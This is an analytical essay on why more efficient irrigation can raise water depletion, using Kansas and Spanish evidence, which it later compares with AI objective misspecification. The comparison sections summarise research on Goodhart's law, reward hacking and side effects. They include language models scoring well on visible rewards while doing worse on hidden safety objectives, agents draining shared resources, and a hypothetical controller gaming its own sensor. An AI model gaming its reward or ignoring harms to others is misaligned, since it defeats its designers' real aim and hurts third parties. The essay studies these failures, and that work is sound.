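Farmers kept irrigating about as much land as before. *Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation* (Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) attributes 72% of the reduction in water use to more efficient watering, 19% to a switch to crops that need less water, and 9% to a smaller irrigated area. The efficiency gains came largely from scheduling irrigation, monitoring soil moisture and planting corn less densely. Farmers made these changes themselves, using better information, so the results are evidence about sensors and management, not automatic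 control.

Incomes held up inside the area. *Using OpenET to Determine the Impact of Groundwater Conservation* (Golden, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 corn growers there with 11 outside. Those inside applied 10.3 inches of water, compared with 13.4 outside, and harvested 218.0 bushels an acre, compared with 220.6. Their cash flow was $375 an acre, compared with $360, largely because they spent less on pumping. Orduña Alegría and colleagues give the gain in cash flow as 33%, but that matches the gain per inch of water ($36 against $27). The gain per acre was about 4%. Golden and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to be statistically valid.

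The cap may have reduced the water crops consumed by much less than it reduced pumping. Golden and colleagues calculated corn yields from satellite estimates of evapotranspiration, and their preliminary results show no significant effect of the cap on those yields. Because their formula is linear, with 16.85 bushels for each inch of evapotranspiration, the satellite data also show no clear drop in consumption. By the same formula, the growers' 2.6-bushel difference in yield corresponds to only 0.15 inches of evapotranspiration, although they applied 3.1 inches less water. If those growers are typical, most of the water they stopped pumping had been draining past the roots.

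Yet the aquifer's average decline slowed from 42.7 cm a year before the cap to 18.3 cm a year after it, according to Orduña Alegría and colleagues. They call this a reduction of about 65%, although the two figures give 57%. A delay in seepage could reconcile the two findings. Butler, Bohling and colleagues report in *Net Inflow* that the water table in this district lies beneath an average of 43 metres of unsaturated ground, through which water moves slowly, so seepage from the years of heavier watering may still be arriving. Orduña Alegría and colleagues expect inflow to the aquifer to drop eventually and the decline to speed up again, though not to its old rate. They think the cap could add 25 to 35 years to the aquifer's usable life, but this estimate is highly uncertain.

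### Smaller licences in Spain

In the Guadalquivir basin in southern Spain, the authorities combined irrigation upgrades with smaller water quotas and a ban on expanding irrigated land. A survey of 36,000 hectares there found that withdrawals fell by 30%.

Berbel and colleagues' review of the Spanish programme shows why the quota mattered. Withdrawals fell only slightly and consumption rose where crops had been short of water and farms kept their full quota. Where crops already had enough water and the authorities cut the quota, withdrawals fell by 25% to 30% on the same land, with no detectable change in consumption. For schemes that cut quotas but added land, Berbel and colleagues also list no change in consumption in their summary, but write in the main text that more irrigated land means more consumption. The main text is more plausible, unless each hectare consumed less than before.

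So the smaller licences seem to have prevented a rebound without freeing much water in total. This is consistent with the rise in irrigation efficiency in Andalusia, the region that contains most of the basin, from 65% in 2005 to 87% in 2015. With that increase, a farm can lose 25% of its withdrawal and still give its crops as much water as before, so only a deeper cut would reduce crop consumption.

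The basin still benefited, because water that farms no longer divert can stay in reservoirs until it is needed, instead of seeping back with fertiliser in it at times managers can't control. The basin's official plan estimates that the chance of irrigation supply failing dropped from 33% to 18%. But farmers used the more reliable supply to replace crops such as cotton with olives and citrus, which need water even in a dry year.

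Some of the fall in withdrawals would have happened without new equipment. Berbel and colleagues cite a comparison of nearby areas in the Valencia region, in which withdrawals fell by up to 50% where farms had upgraded. They also fell by 25% where farms had not upgraded, because the water authority had tightened its policy everywhere.

The European Union has tried to secure water for nature by making subsidies conditional on at least half of the "water saved" going to environmental goals. The result depends on how officials measure the saving. In the worked example, a pump meter would record a potential saving of 33.3 units. If the river received half of that, the farm could still withdraw 83.3 units, and depletion would rise from 65 to 76 units. The river would carry more water just below the farm's intake, but the basin as a whole would have less.

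### A price for each unit

Farmers who pay for water by the acre don't lower their bill by using less of it. In *Inefficient Water Pricing and Incentives for Conservation*, Chakravorty, Dar and Emerick (2023) tested what difference this makes in Bangladesh. They studied alternate wetting and drying, a method of growing rice without keeping the field constantly flooded. The farmer sinks a perforated pipe into the soil to see how far the water has dropped, and floods the field again only when the water falls below a set depth.

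In Chakravorty, Dar and Emerick's first randomised trial, the method saved water and raised profits only in villages where farmers paid for each additional unit of water, not where they paid a fixed charge for the season. The trial assigned the method at random but not the form of payment, so the two sets of villages may have differed in other ways. In a second randomised trial, they encouraged farmers to switch voluntarily to paying by the hour of pumping, but this did not save water because the offer was not enough to make farmers invest in saving it.

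The result under fixed charges fits the drip trial in Andhra Pradesh, where an extra litre cost nothing to pump and efficient equipment did not reduce pumping. But the Bangladesh result is also for water use on the farm. Flooded rice fields lose a lot of water to seepage, and some of it may refill the wells that supplied them, so the saving to the aquifer could be much smaller than the saving on the farm.

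Charging for water can also reduce water use without new equipment. Lambert and colleagues cite a study by Smith and others (2017) in which a tax on groundwater led Colorado farmers to irrigate 33% less intensively and to replace some water-intensive crops.

Raising the price of water may reduce withdrawal less once irrigation is efficient, however. In Berbel and colleagues' maize model, moving to drip cuts withdrawal by 35% when water costs are low. Raising those costs tenfold increases the total cut only to about 36%, because a farm with drip has little excess use left to cut. In their example of a farm already short of water, the price has no effect on withdrawal until water costs about a quarter of what the crop could earn. Subsidising drip lines may therefore make pricing a less effective way for a government to manage demand.

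### What efficiency adds under a limit

Lambert and colleagues set out how a cap changes the decision of a farm that maximises profit. The farm waters its crop up to the point where:

- value of the last unit of water = cost of pumping it + shadow price of the cap

The shadow price is the most the farm would pay for permission to pump one more unit of water. If the farm pumps less than its cap allows, the shadow price is zero and water use can still rebound up to the cap. Once the cap binds, withdrawal stays the same whatever equipment the farm owns. The cap causes the cut in withdrawal, and efficient equipment reduces how much harvest the farm loses by complying.

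*Stabilizing water levels in aquifer possible, survey shows* (University of Kansas, 2017) reports that soil probes and efficient sprinklers made the cuts in Sheridan 6 easier to achieve. Easier cuts can help a limit keep political support. When the wider district offered Sheridan 6 farmers a looser allocation of 66 inches in 2018, they voted to keep their limit of 55 inches, which suggests they did not expect it to ruin them. Without a limit, the same tools might have done harm. Lambert and colleagues cite a simulation of the same area by Ashwell and Peterson (2016), which concluded that subsidies for efficient equipment could increase groundwater use.

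It matters which quantity the cap limits. The table returns to the worked example, in which 87.5% of the unconsumed water is recoverable.

| Limit | Efficiency | Withdrawal | Crop consumption | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal capped at 80 | 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| Withdrawal capped at 80 | 0.9 | 80 | 72 | 73 |
| Depletion capped at 52 | 0.9 | 57 | 51.3 | 52 |

In this example, the upgrade raises depletion by 40% under a fixed cap on withdrawal, even though the farm complies. Under a cap on depletion, the farm must cut its withdrawal from 80 to 57 units after the upgrade, but its crop can still consume 7% more than before because the upgrade stops losses that nobody could recover. A regulator who can measure only withdrawals would need to lower the cap as equipment improves.

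### Where limits fall short

A cap can be too high to protect the aquifer. Butler and colleagues plot each year's pumping against the change in the water table to find how much pumping would keep it steady for at least the next several years. For Sheridan 6, Lambert and colleagues put that level at about 15,500 acre-feet a year, but the cap allows an average of 22,800. Farmers have used less than the cap allows, but would need to cut their pumping by about another 19% to stop the decline. They have renewed the cap twice without lowering it.

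Total pumping in Sheridan 6 stayed so far below the limit that Lambert and colleagues conclude the cap was never binding. That conclusion may go too far, because some farms can reach their limits while the area's total stays below its own. A farmer with a five-year allocation also has good reason to save some of it for a drought. Either way, the cap seems to have worked partly by prompting farmers to find out how little water their crops needed, which a simple profit model would not predict.

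Other Kansas districts have found this hard to repeat. Orduña Alegría and colleagues report a statistically significant fall in water use in only one other area with such a plan. The cap covering Sheridan 6's whole district set modest goals, and Butler and colleagues report that by 2020 it had not discernibly changed the rate of decline. The cut in pumping needed to hold the water table steady also varies from place to place. In south-west Kansas, it is 18% in Finney County and 37% to 40% in Stevens County, so a uniform limit could be stricter than Finney needs and still too lax for Stevens.

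A proposal for stricter limits in one part of south-west Kansas has met a lot of resistance, although many farmers there accept that something must change. The district wants to cut water use by 27.7% over 20 years to stabilise the aquifer, and more than 200 farmers gathered to hear the proposal, according to KCUR (2026), a public radio station. Results from elsewhere in the state may help to persuade the farmers. Circle of Blue's *Kansas Farmers Dramatically and Profitably Pare Water for Irrigation* reports that Golden's analysis of a newer cap in Wichita County was also finding no loss of net revenue.

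Enforcement is easier where somebody can see who is pumping. In 2022, 99.6% of the wells that reported water use in the Kansas groundwater districts had flow meters (Whittemore, Butler and Wilson, 2023, *2023 Status of the High Plains Aquifer in Kansas*). Spain has had weaker control over its groundwater. Cheaper pumping gave farmers access to aquifers they had not tapped before, and drip lines let them spread that water over more land. Berbel and colleagues believe that this expansion raised consumption more than the upgrade programme did. The irrigated area in the Guadalquivir basin has continued to grow slowly despite the ban, and at the time of their review nobody had evaluated how well Spain's limits worked.

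A limit on river water can thus push farmers towards wells, and a limit on one group of wells can benefit neighbouring well users. Sheridan 6 covers only 2% of its groundwater district. As its water table declines less than the water table around it, less groundwater is likely to flow in from the sides. Some of the water its farmers save will therefore stay under the land of neighbours, who may pump 76 inches for every 55 inches pumped in Sheridan 6.

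## Is this the same failure as an AI system optimising the wrong objective?

The soil probes that helped Sheridan 6 farmers stay within their cap might have increased depletion on a farm without one, so it is hard to say whether the fault lies in the equipment, its objective or the rules around it. AI safety researchers study a failure that looks similar, in which a system does well on the objective its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted. Whether irrigation is an example of this failure depends on whose objective is meant.

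### Three optimisers

When a farm automates irrigation with a subsidy, the controller keeps crop stress and water costs low on one field, while the farmer seeks profit from the whole farm. The agency paying the subsidy wants more water left in the basin, and it uses either irrigation efficiency or the reduction in farm withdrawals as a proxy for that.

All three can get good figures while the basin loses water. In one case from the worked example, efficiency rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and withdrawal falls from 100 units to 80, but depletion rises from 65 to 73.

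| Optimiser | What it optimises | Result in the example | Is the wider goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Low crop stress and low water cost | 20% less pumping and moist soil | Yes, the buyer wanted a good crop for less pumping |
| Farmer | Profit | 20% more crop consumption, so probably a larger harvest | Yes, if the gains cover the cost of the equipment |
| Agency | Efficiency, or water not withdrawn | Efficiency up by half, withdrawal down by a fifth | No, other users have 8 units less |

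Only the agency's goal fails. The same thing happened in the Rio Grande model, which included no control software. Farm income rose and farmers applied less water, but their crops consumed more.

The farmer's success may not last if the aquifer drops and pumping becomes more expensive. But where many farms share the aquifer, the others bear most of that cost, so profit captures nearly everything the farmer wants. The agency, not the farmer, is using a badly chosen measure.

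### Goodhart's law and the agency's proxy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

Withdrawal is a good example. On farms like the one in the worked example before its upgrade, depletion is always 65% of withdrawal, so ranking them by pump meter readings also ranks them by depletion. After the upgrade, depletion is 91.25% of withdrawal. An agency that applied the old ratio to an upgraded farm withdrawing 80 units would estimate its depletion at 52 units, when the true figure is 73.

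Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and they fit irrigation to different degrees.

A **regressional** failure occurs because an imperfect measure contains error, so choosing the highest scores tends to select scores that error has inflated. An agency that funds the applicants who predict the largest savings will tend to pick those who overestimate. In the simplest model, though, the chosen projects still do better than average on the true goal. This mechanism can therefore explain why savings are smaller than predicted, but not why depletion would rise.

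In an extremal failure, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. The peak in water use in the Ningxia simulation is nearly the opposite, because efficiency was a better guide at high values than at moderate ones, where it was misleading.

A **causal** failure can occur when acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The regulator may have understood the original relationship correctly. This type of failure fits irrigation subsidies most closely, because raising efficiency also lowers the cost of each unit consumed.

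In the **adversarial** form, other people have goals of their own. The best-known version is the cobra effect, named after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent raises the regulator's metric by changing something the regulator had treated as fixed. Farmers do change the irrigated area, which an agency may have treated as fixed, but unlike the cobra breeders, they do it for the harvest and not to raise the agency's metric.

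Goodhart effects also differ in severity, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) tries to formalise these differences. A subsidy that leaves water consumption roughly unchanged, as California's SWEEP grants seem to have done, is a milder failure than one that increases depletion.

An agency may still keep funding equipment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent receives a slight reward for reaching an intermediate step. Under some settings, an agent following the highest-scoring policy stays at that step and never reaches the final goal. Efficient equipment is an intermediate step towards more water in the river, and an agency that reports acres converted each year gets credit for that step whether or not the river gains any.

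### Side effect or reward hacking?

Two older terms from AI safety, negative side effects and reward hacking, apply more directly to the controller. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists them as separate ways for an objective to go wrong.

A negative side effect occurs when an objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, which knocks over a vase in its way because the reward does not include the vase. Reward hacking occurs when an objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes.

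When a controller dries up a neighbour's well, the harm fits the description of a side effect, because the controller's reward ignores what the drainage was worth to anyone else. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, and add that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Less drainage into a salty aquifer would be an example of a welcome side effect.

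Reward hacking would be different. For example, a controller might learn to wet only the soil around its own probe, keeping the readings high while the crop dried out. The farmer would bear the loss. Nothing like this was reported in the field trials described earlier. The maize optimiser that ran without limits came closer, since its plan was profitable only in its own predictions, and the farm again bore the loss.

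A broader definition of reward hacking gives much the same answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds: behaviour that is valid under a flawed scoring rule but conflicts with the underlying goal, and behaviour that exploits gaps in the environment where the system learns. Both require the system to do something its designer didn't want, whereas the irrigation controller achieved what its designer wanted, a healthy crop with little pumping.

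The agency's case is less clear, because some definitions of reward hacking don't require a trick. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it by its outcome. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing way of behaving, called the base policy, and optimising the proxy must then produce less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed does worse than the human drivers. An irrigation subsidy can meet this test. Lower withdrawal went with lower depletion before the upgrade, but afterwards withdrawal is down by a fifth and depletion is higher than before.

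### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising an incomplete objective must end badly. Their model has one person and one robot. A list of L numbers, s, describes the state of the world, with one number for each attribute the person values. They assume that:

- the person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute;
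- the attributes share limited resources, so that only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where C also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take;
- the robot's proxy rises with every attribute it counts, but it counts fewer than L of them;
- the robot keeps moving through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit.

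All three functions are continuous. The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have maximised it.

Whether reaching the floor is a disaster depends partly on a condition called compactness: for every level of utility u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. In their second result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when incomplete objectives can do unlimited harm. Unlimited here means that, for any u and any incomplete proxy,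 optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that, among all feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a counted one, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough to allow the cut. This gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so a robot that optimises fully must end up with utility below u.

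In their illustration, a company values four things about a recommender system: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy it optimises includes only two of these. Whichever two are included, optimising the proxy eventually leaves total utility lower than it was at the start.

### The theorem applied to a river

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water a year, and the useful part is divided into crop consumption, water left in the river, and seepage that reaches the neighbours' wells. These three compete because they cannot total more than 100. A controller is rewarded for crop consumption, up to the point where the crop is fully watered, and for leaving water in the river, because pumping costs money. It is not rewarded for seepage. Under the theorem, seepage would therefore fall to its minimum of zero.

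The table starts from the worked example and assumes that the controller could remove all other losses too.

| | Crop consumption | Left in river | Seepage to wells | Total for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| After, same crop consumption | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| After, higher crop consumption | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The omitted attribute has reached its floor in both later rows, as the theorem predicts, but other users gain 5 units in one row and lose 5 in the other. The total falls only if crop consumption rises above 65.

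In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and a real floor may be too high. In the table, for example, seepage cannot go below zero, so the neighbours can lose at most 35 units. Neth also finds compactness too strict, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If the condition holds and the robot settles on a final state, that state must be worse than the starting state.

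Actual Balance makes the answer depend on the basin. If a canal can carry river water to the neighbours, the middle row is better than the starting point, so the condition fails. If the neighbours have only their wells, the condition may hold, because no amount of extra river water replaces what they lost. Timing can also matter. In the Yakima basin, extra water in spring does not easily replace the summer return flow.

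### Which assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the proxy always rises with more of what it measures. A controller's stress penalty drops to zero once the soil is wet enough, and any further water only adds cost. Farm profit comes closer to meeting the assumption, since a farmer can add a second crop or another field, but the farmer still stops adding water when another unit would no longer increase profit.

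The theorem also holds the resource limits fixed while the robot gets steadily closer to the best state within them. New irrigation equipment changes which outcomes are possible. Before the upgrade, no schedule could have given the crop 60 units and left 40 in the river. The theorem describes where an optimiser ends up, so it doesn't determine whether a given improvement in equipment will raise or lower depletion, which depends on the elasticity in the earlier formulas.

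The most serious mismatch is that the person in the model values every attribute and suffers when the robot neglects one, whereas a farmer who buys a controller may care little about the neighbour's well. The objective then covers nearly everything the farmer values but omits things that matter to people who had no part in choosing it. We could treat everyone in the basin as the person in the model, but as a group they never gave the controller its instructions.

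An outcome can also be worse than the best possible one without being worse than before. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that a policy can be optimal for a reward with a missing term but suboptimal for the complete reward. The middle row of the table could be an example if another arrangement would have served the neighbours better, even though the basin as a whole still gains.

Adding the missing attribute does not guarantee a good result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that count everything people value but weigh it differently. If there is a bad state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads to it. For example, if a unit of water earns a farm 20 cents and its loss costs other users 50 cents, a controller whose reward charges 10 cents for it would still use the water. Cross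 and colleagues show that such proxies exist, but not how often a designer would produce one.

### How good is the analogy?

The strongest reason to call this the same failure is that the omitted quantity falls because the included one improves. A controller improves its score on water use partly by letting less water drain past the roots, and that drainage supplied someone else. Many external effects lack this link. Pump noise, for example, annoys the neighbours, but more noise would not raise the controller's score.

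Recent tests of language models show a related pattern. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small grid-world tasks, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Leading models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden objective, even without training on the tasks. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Flood irrigation was also safe for the neighbours by accident, since it filled their wells without farmers intending it to.

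These tests deliberately hide an objective from a system to see what it does. An irrigation controller has no data about the well, so its results are not evidence that it would ignore a neighbour it could take into account.

Three objections count against the analogy:

- The controller exploits no flaw. This rules out reward hacking in the narrow sense, but side effects need no flaw.
- People decide to plant more land or grow thirstier crops. This is right about much of the harm. It does not cover fuller watering of the same crop, which a controller can bring about with no new decision by the farmer.
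- Anyone who knew the basin's hydrology could have predicted the harm. But people can predict a broken vase too. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer who worries about one vase can simply penalise breaking it. They think the hard part is the number of different things that a robot might damage.

The failure in irrigation is more predictable than those in the more alarming arguments about advanced AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. It sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. The designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about human preferences to prevent the catastrophe through the objective alone.

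An irrigation objective leaves out far less than an objective meant to capture human values. Much of what it omits is a few physical quantities, such as depletion, that hydrologists know how to define. Irrigation is therefore poor evidence for the claim that human values are too complex to write down. The harm also does not require an unusually capable system, since a drip line with a hand valve can cause it.

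Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can both prevent disaster and produce good outcomes. Montana's leaky canals, which refill the aquifers, are a crude example of such a limit.

### A failure of water rights?

On a rival reading, the controller's objective is irrelevant. Casado Pérez (2016), in *Inefficient Efficiency*, argues that better irrigation systems and crops that need less water will not cut water consumption unless the law changes how it defines and allocates water rights. Lankford and Scott (2023), in *The paracommons of competition for resource savings*, treat saved water as something that irrigators, nature and the rest of society compete for. On this view, conservation always redistributes water, and the saved water goes to whoever has the best claim or the nearest pump.

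The worked example strongly supports this argument. Suppose a designer builds a controller to protect the basin by holding its field's depletion at the old level of 65 units. At an efficiency of 0.9, it withdraws 71.2 units. The farmer has a right to withdraw 100, so 28.8 remain. If the farmer uses them on a second field with the same equipment, that field depletes 26.3 units. The farm's total depletion is then 91.25 units, the same as if a controller without this limit had used all 100 units on one field.

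The farmer could also switch the controller off or buy another brand. As long as the law lets people profit from water that others depend on, giving one device a better objective mostly moves the harm to another device. An enforced limit on depletion would protect the basin even if the controller's reward didn't account for depletion.

But a law can also target the wrong quantity, as a reward function can. A cap on withdrawal is a proxy, and an irrigation upgrade under a fixed cap can increase depletion, as in the earlier example. *More efficient irrigation doesn't help the environment*, an Open Forum commentary on Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, argues that capping extraction made water more valuable, so irrigators put more effort into controlling it and irrigated more land more intensively. It offers little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible where the law limits withdrawal and leaves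 return flow unprotected. Better water rights would have to specify the right quantity, which is a problem of writing objectives.

Part of the disagreement is over what "alignment" means. LaCroix (2026) treats the alignment of AI with human values as a structural problem that includes who sets a system's objectives, how people evaluate it, and whether the communities it affects can contest those decisions. A neighbour's lack of say over a shared aquifer is part of an alignment failure under that definition. The more common definition is narrower and compares a system's behaviour with its designer's intentions. By that standard, the controller is aligned and the fault lies in the water law.

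### What would tell the two readings apart?

The readings differ in more than words, because they lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the controller's objective is the main cause | If water rights and prices are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the extra consumption occurs | Mostly on the automated field, with the same crop | Mostly on new land, in new crops or on other farms |
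| Compare software with manual scheduling, using the same equipment and rights | Depletion is higher under software | Little difference |
| Use the same controller under different water rules | Similar effects everywhere | Effects differ widely and may change sign |
| Add depletion to the objective and leave the rules alone | The whole farm depletes less | Other fields take up most of the saving |

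Existing evidence is relevant to two of these tests, and all of it comes from equipment that people controlled. The Indian subsidy programme had opposite effects depending on how widely farmers shared their groundwater, which favours the interpretation based on rights.

Evidence on where the extra water goes is more mixed. Li found that about half of the Kansas rebound came from heavier watering. On an automated farm, a controller would decide how much to water, so software could be responsible for a substantial share of any future rebound, even though it had no role in the Kansas one.

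Nobody has yet run the other two tests on depletion. Results from the tomato trial in Puglia weakly suggest that software can raise consumption on an unchanged field, but the trial did not measure consumption. A better experiment would randomly assign farms to an ordinary controller or one that also penalises depletion, in districts with and without an enforced depletion limit. It would need to measure evapotranspiration across each whole farm, because water saved on the automated field could be consumed on the next one.

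That experiment could also show that the two causes interact. A better objective might save water only where a limit stops the farmer from using it elsewhere, and farmers might lose less of their harvest under a limit if their controllers took depletion into account. For now, the water-rights explanation is better supported, mainly because farms produced the paradox long before they had control software. That explanation would be weaker if farmers let software choose their crops and the area they irrigate, because most of the harm now comes through those decisions, and the controller's objective would then govern them.

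## Do other automated agents show the same pattern?

Farmers who let software choose their crops and acreage would still share an aquifer with neighbours doing the same. Some of the harm arises because many users share the loss from each unit of water pumped, regardless of return flow. The same problem can occur wherever automated agents draw on a shared resource.

### The shared-aquifer game

Suppose N identical farms pump from one aquifer and none of the water seeps back. A farm that pumps w units earns a benefit of aw − (b/2)w², so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. Every unit that anyone pumps also lowers the water table, which costs the farms c in total, split equally among them. Each farm's profit is then:

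- profit = aw − (b/2)w² − (c/N) × total pumping by all farms

A farm that maximises its own profit pumps until the last unit is worth only its own share of the damage, so a − bw = c/N. To maximise their joint profit, the farms would have to stop sooner, when the last unit is worth the whole of the damage and a − bw = c. Solving for w gives:

- individual optimum: w = (a − c/N)/b
- joint optimum: w = (a − c)/b

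The next table uses invented values of a = $10, b = $0.10 and c = $6.

| | Pumping per farm | Profit per farm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum, for any N | 40 | $80 |
| Individual optimum, N = 2 | 70 | $35 |
| Individual optimum, N = 10 | 94 | −$65.80 |

Each farm ignores half the damage it does when there are two farms, and nine tenths when there are ten. The ten farms would all be better off if nobody pumped at all. But a farm that cut back to 40 on its own would lose $211.60 instead of $65.80, because the other nine would still be pumping 94.

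Better optimisation on each farm does not close this gap. Suppose ten farmers irrigate by habit, each pumping 60 units and making a profit of $60. One of them buys a program that finds the farm's exact optimum. It raises pumping to 94 units, which earns that farm another $57.80 and costs each neighbour $20.40. Once all ten farms use the program, each makes a loss of $65.80. If the farmers had been pumping 110 units each, the same program would have cut pumping to 94 and reduced everyone's losses. A more exact optimiser brings each farm closer to 94 units, rather than to the 40 that would maximise their combined profit. Predicting the neighbours' behaviour doesn't help either, since 94 is a farm's most profitable choice whatever they do.

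The controllers described earlier have no term for the water table, so in this game they would pump 100 units for any N. A farmer alone on an aquifer would want to pump only 40, so the controller's objective would be seriously wrong. A farmer sharing with nine others would want to pump 94, so matching the objective to the farmer's own interest would save only 6 units. Aligning each controller with its owner therefore reduces pumping less when more farms share the aquifer.

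In *Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory*, Huang, Janovsky and colleagues (2016) solved a more realistic version for five hypothetical farms near Garden City, Kansas. The farmers choose between corn, sorghum and wheat over 20 years, and water flows underground between their farms. A program adjusts all their plans in small steps until no farmer can gain by changing only their own plan, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Although the farmers know the future weather and prices perfectly, the water level beneath their farms still falls faster than in the surrounding aquifer. In the model, pumping limits like those in Sheridan 6 slightly raise the farms' combined profit.

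In another scenario, crops needed 2% less irrigation each year. The farms barely changed what they grew, and the water table fell somewhat more slowly. This is weak evidence against the efficiency paradox because the model excludes much of what causes it. The model subtracts all irrigation from the aquifer and returns none, so every cut in pumping counts as a saving. It also fixes how much irrigation each crop gets, so farms can't water their crops more fully.

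### Language models in a shared fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put language models in a similar position in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. From a full lake, each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

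Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models over 12 simulated months. Many emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent got about 20 tons in total instead of the 120 it would have got with restraint. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another change, in which the prompt told each agent how much everyone could take without the stock shrinking the next month. Groups lasted significantly longer with this information, so some of the original failure was due to poor foresight. The problem in the aquifer game is different, because farms that pump 94 units know exactly what will happen to the water table.

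The 2024 models are out of date, but newer ones can also drain a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in groups of four identical agents. Each agent managed a small electricity producer with a surplus by day and a need for power at night, and was told only to keep its own supply running. The agents shared an energy reserve that renews itself like a fish stock, and they could not communicate or see what the others took.

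All three models preserved the reserve as long as their combined demand was no more than its peak renewal rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve dropped below the level at which it renews fastest. The agents had less power for themselves in later rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that a planner acting for the whole group would have sustained the reserve, as would four ideal selfish optimisers that valued each round at 95% of the one before. The language models behaved more like selfish optimisers that gave the future much less weight. Better optimisation by each agent would have fixed this problem, but it makes things worse for the ten farms that pumped 60 units by habit. The remedy depends on whether agents drain a resource because they don't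 plan far enough ahead or because most of the harm falls on others. An irrigation controller that plans one day ahead on a shared aquifer has both problems.

Reinforcement-learning programs resemble irrigation controllers more closely than language models do. Researchers have trained groups of these programs on harvesting tasks since at least 2017. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, that work showed that the outcome depends on how the agents interact, but did not establish how far the outcome falls short of what was possible.

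### Rules, reasoning and one bad neighbour

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in the GovSim fishery write their own laws. An agent proposes a law as a short program, software checks it, and the group votes. A law that passes is binding in every later round. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if it cannot cover a shortfall from savings. Rehm tested eight models and ran each five times per condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

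| Fish supply | No laws | Laws passed by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful (50 units a round for a need of 35) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little (falling to 28 units) | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, although the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce. The most common proposals were catch limits, which could not feed all five agents because the lake supported only four.

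Two additions each raised the last figure from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was extended reasoning, in which the models work through a problem at length before answering. All 11 successful groups in that condition survived by expelling members, which does not count as starvation. The other was a starting treasury of 100 units, with which 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. An average survival rate would hide that difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

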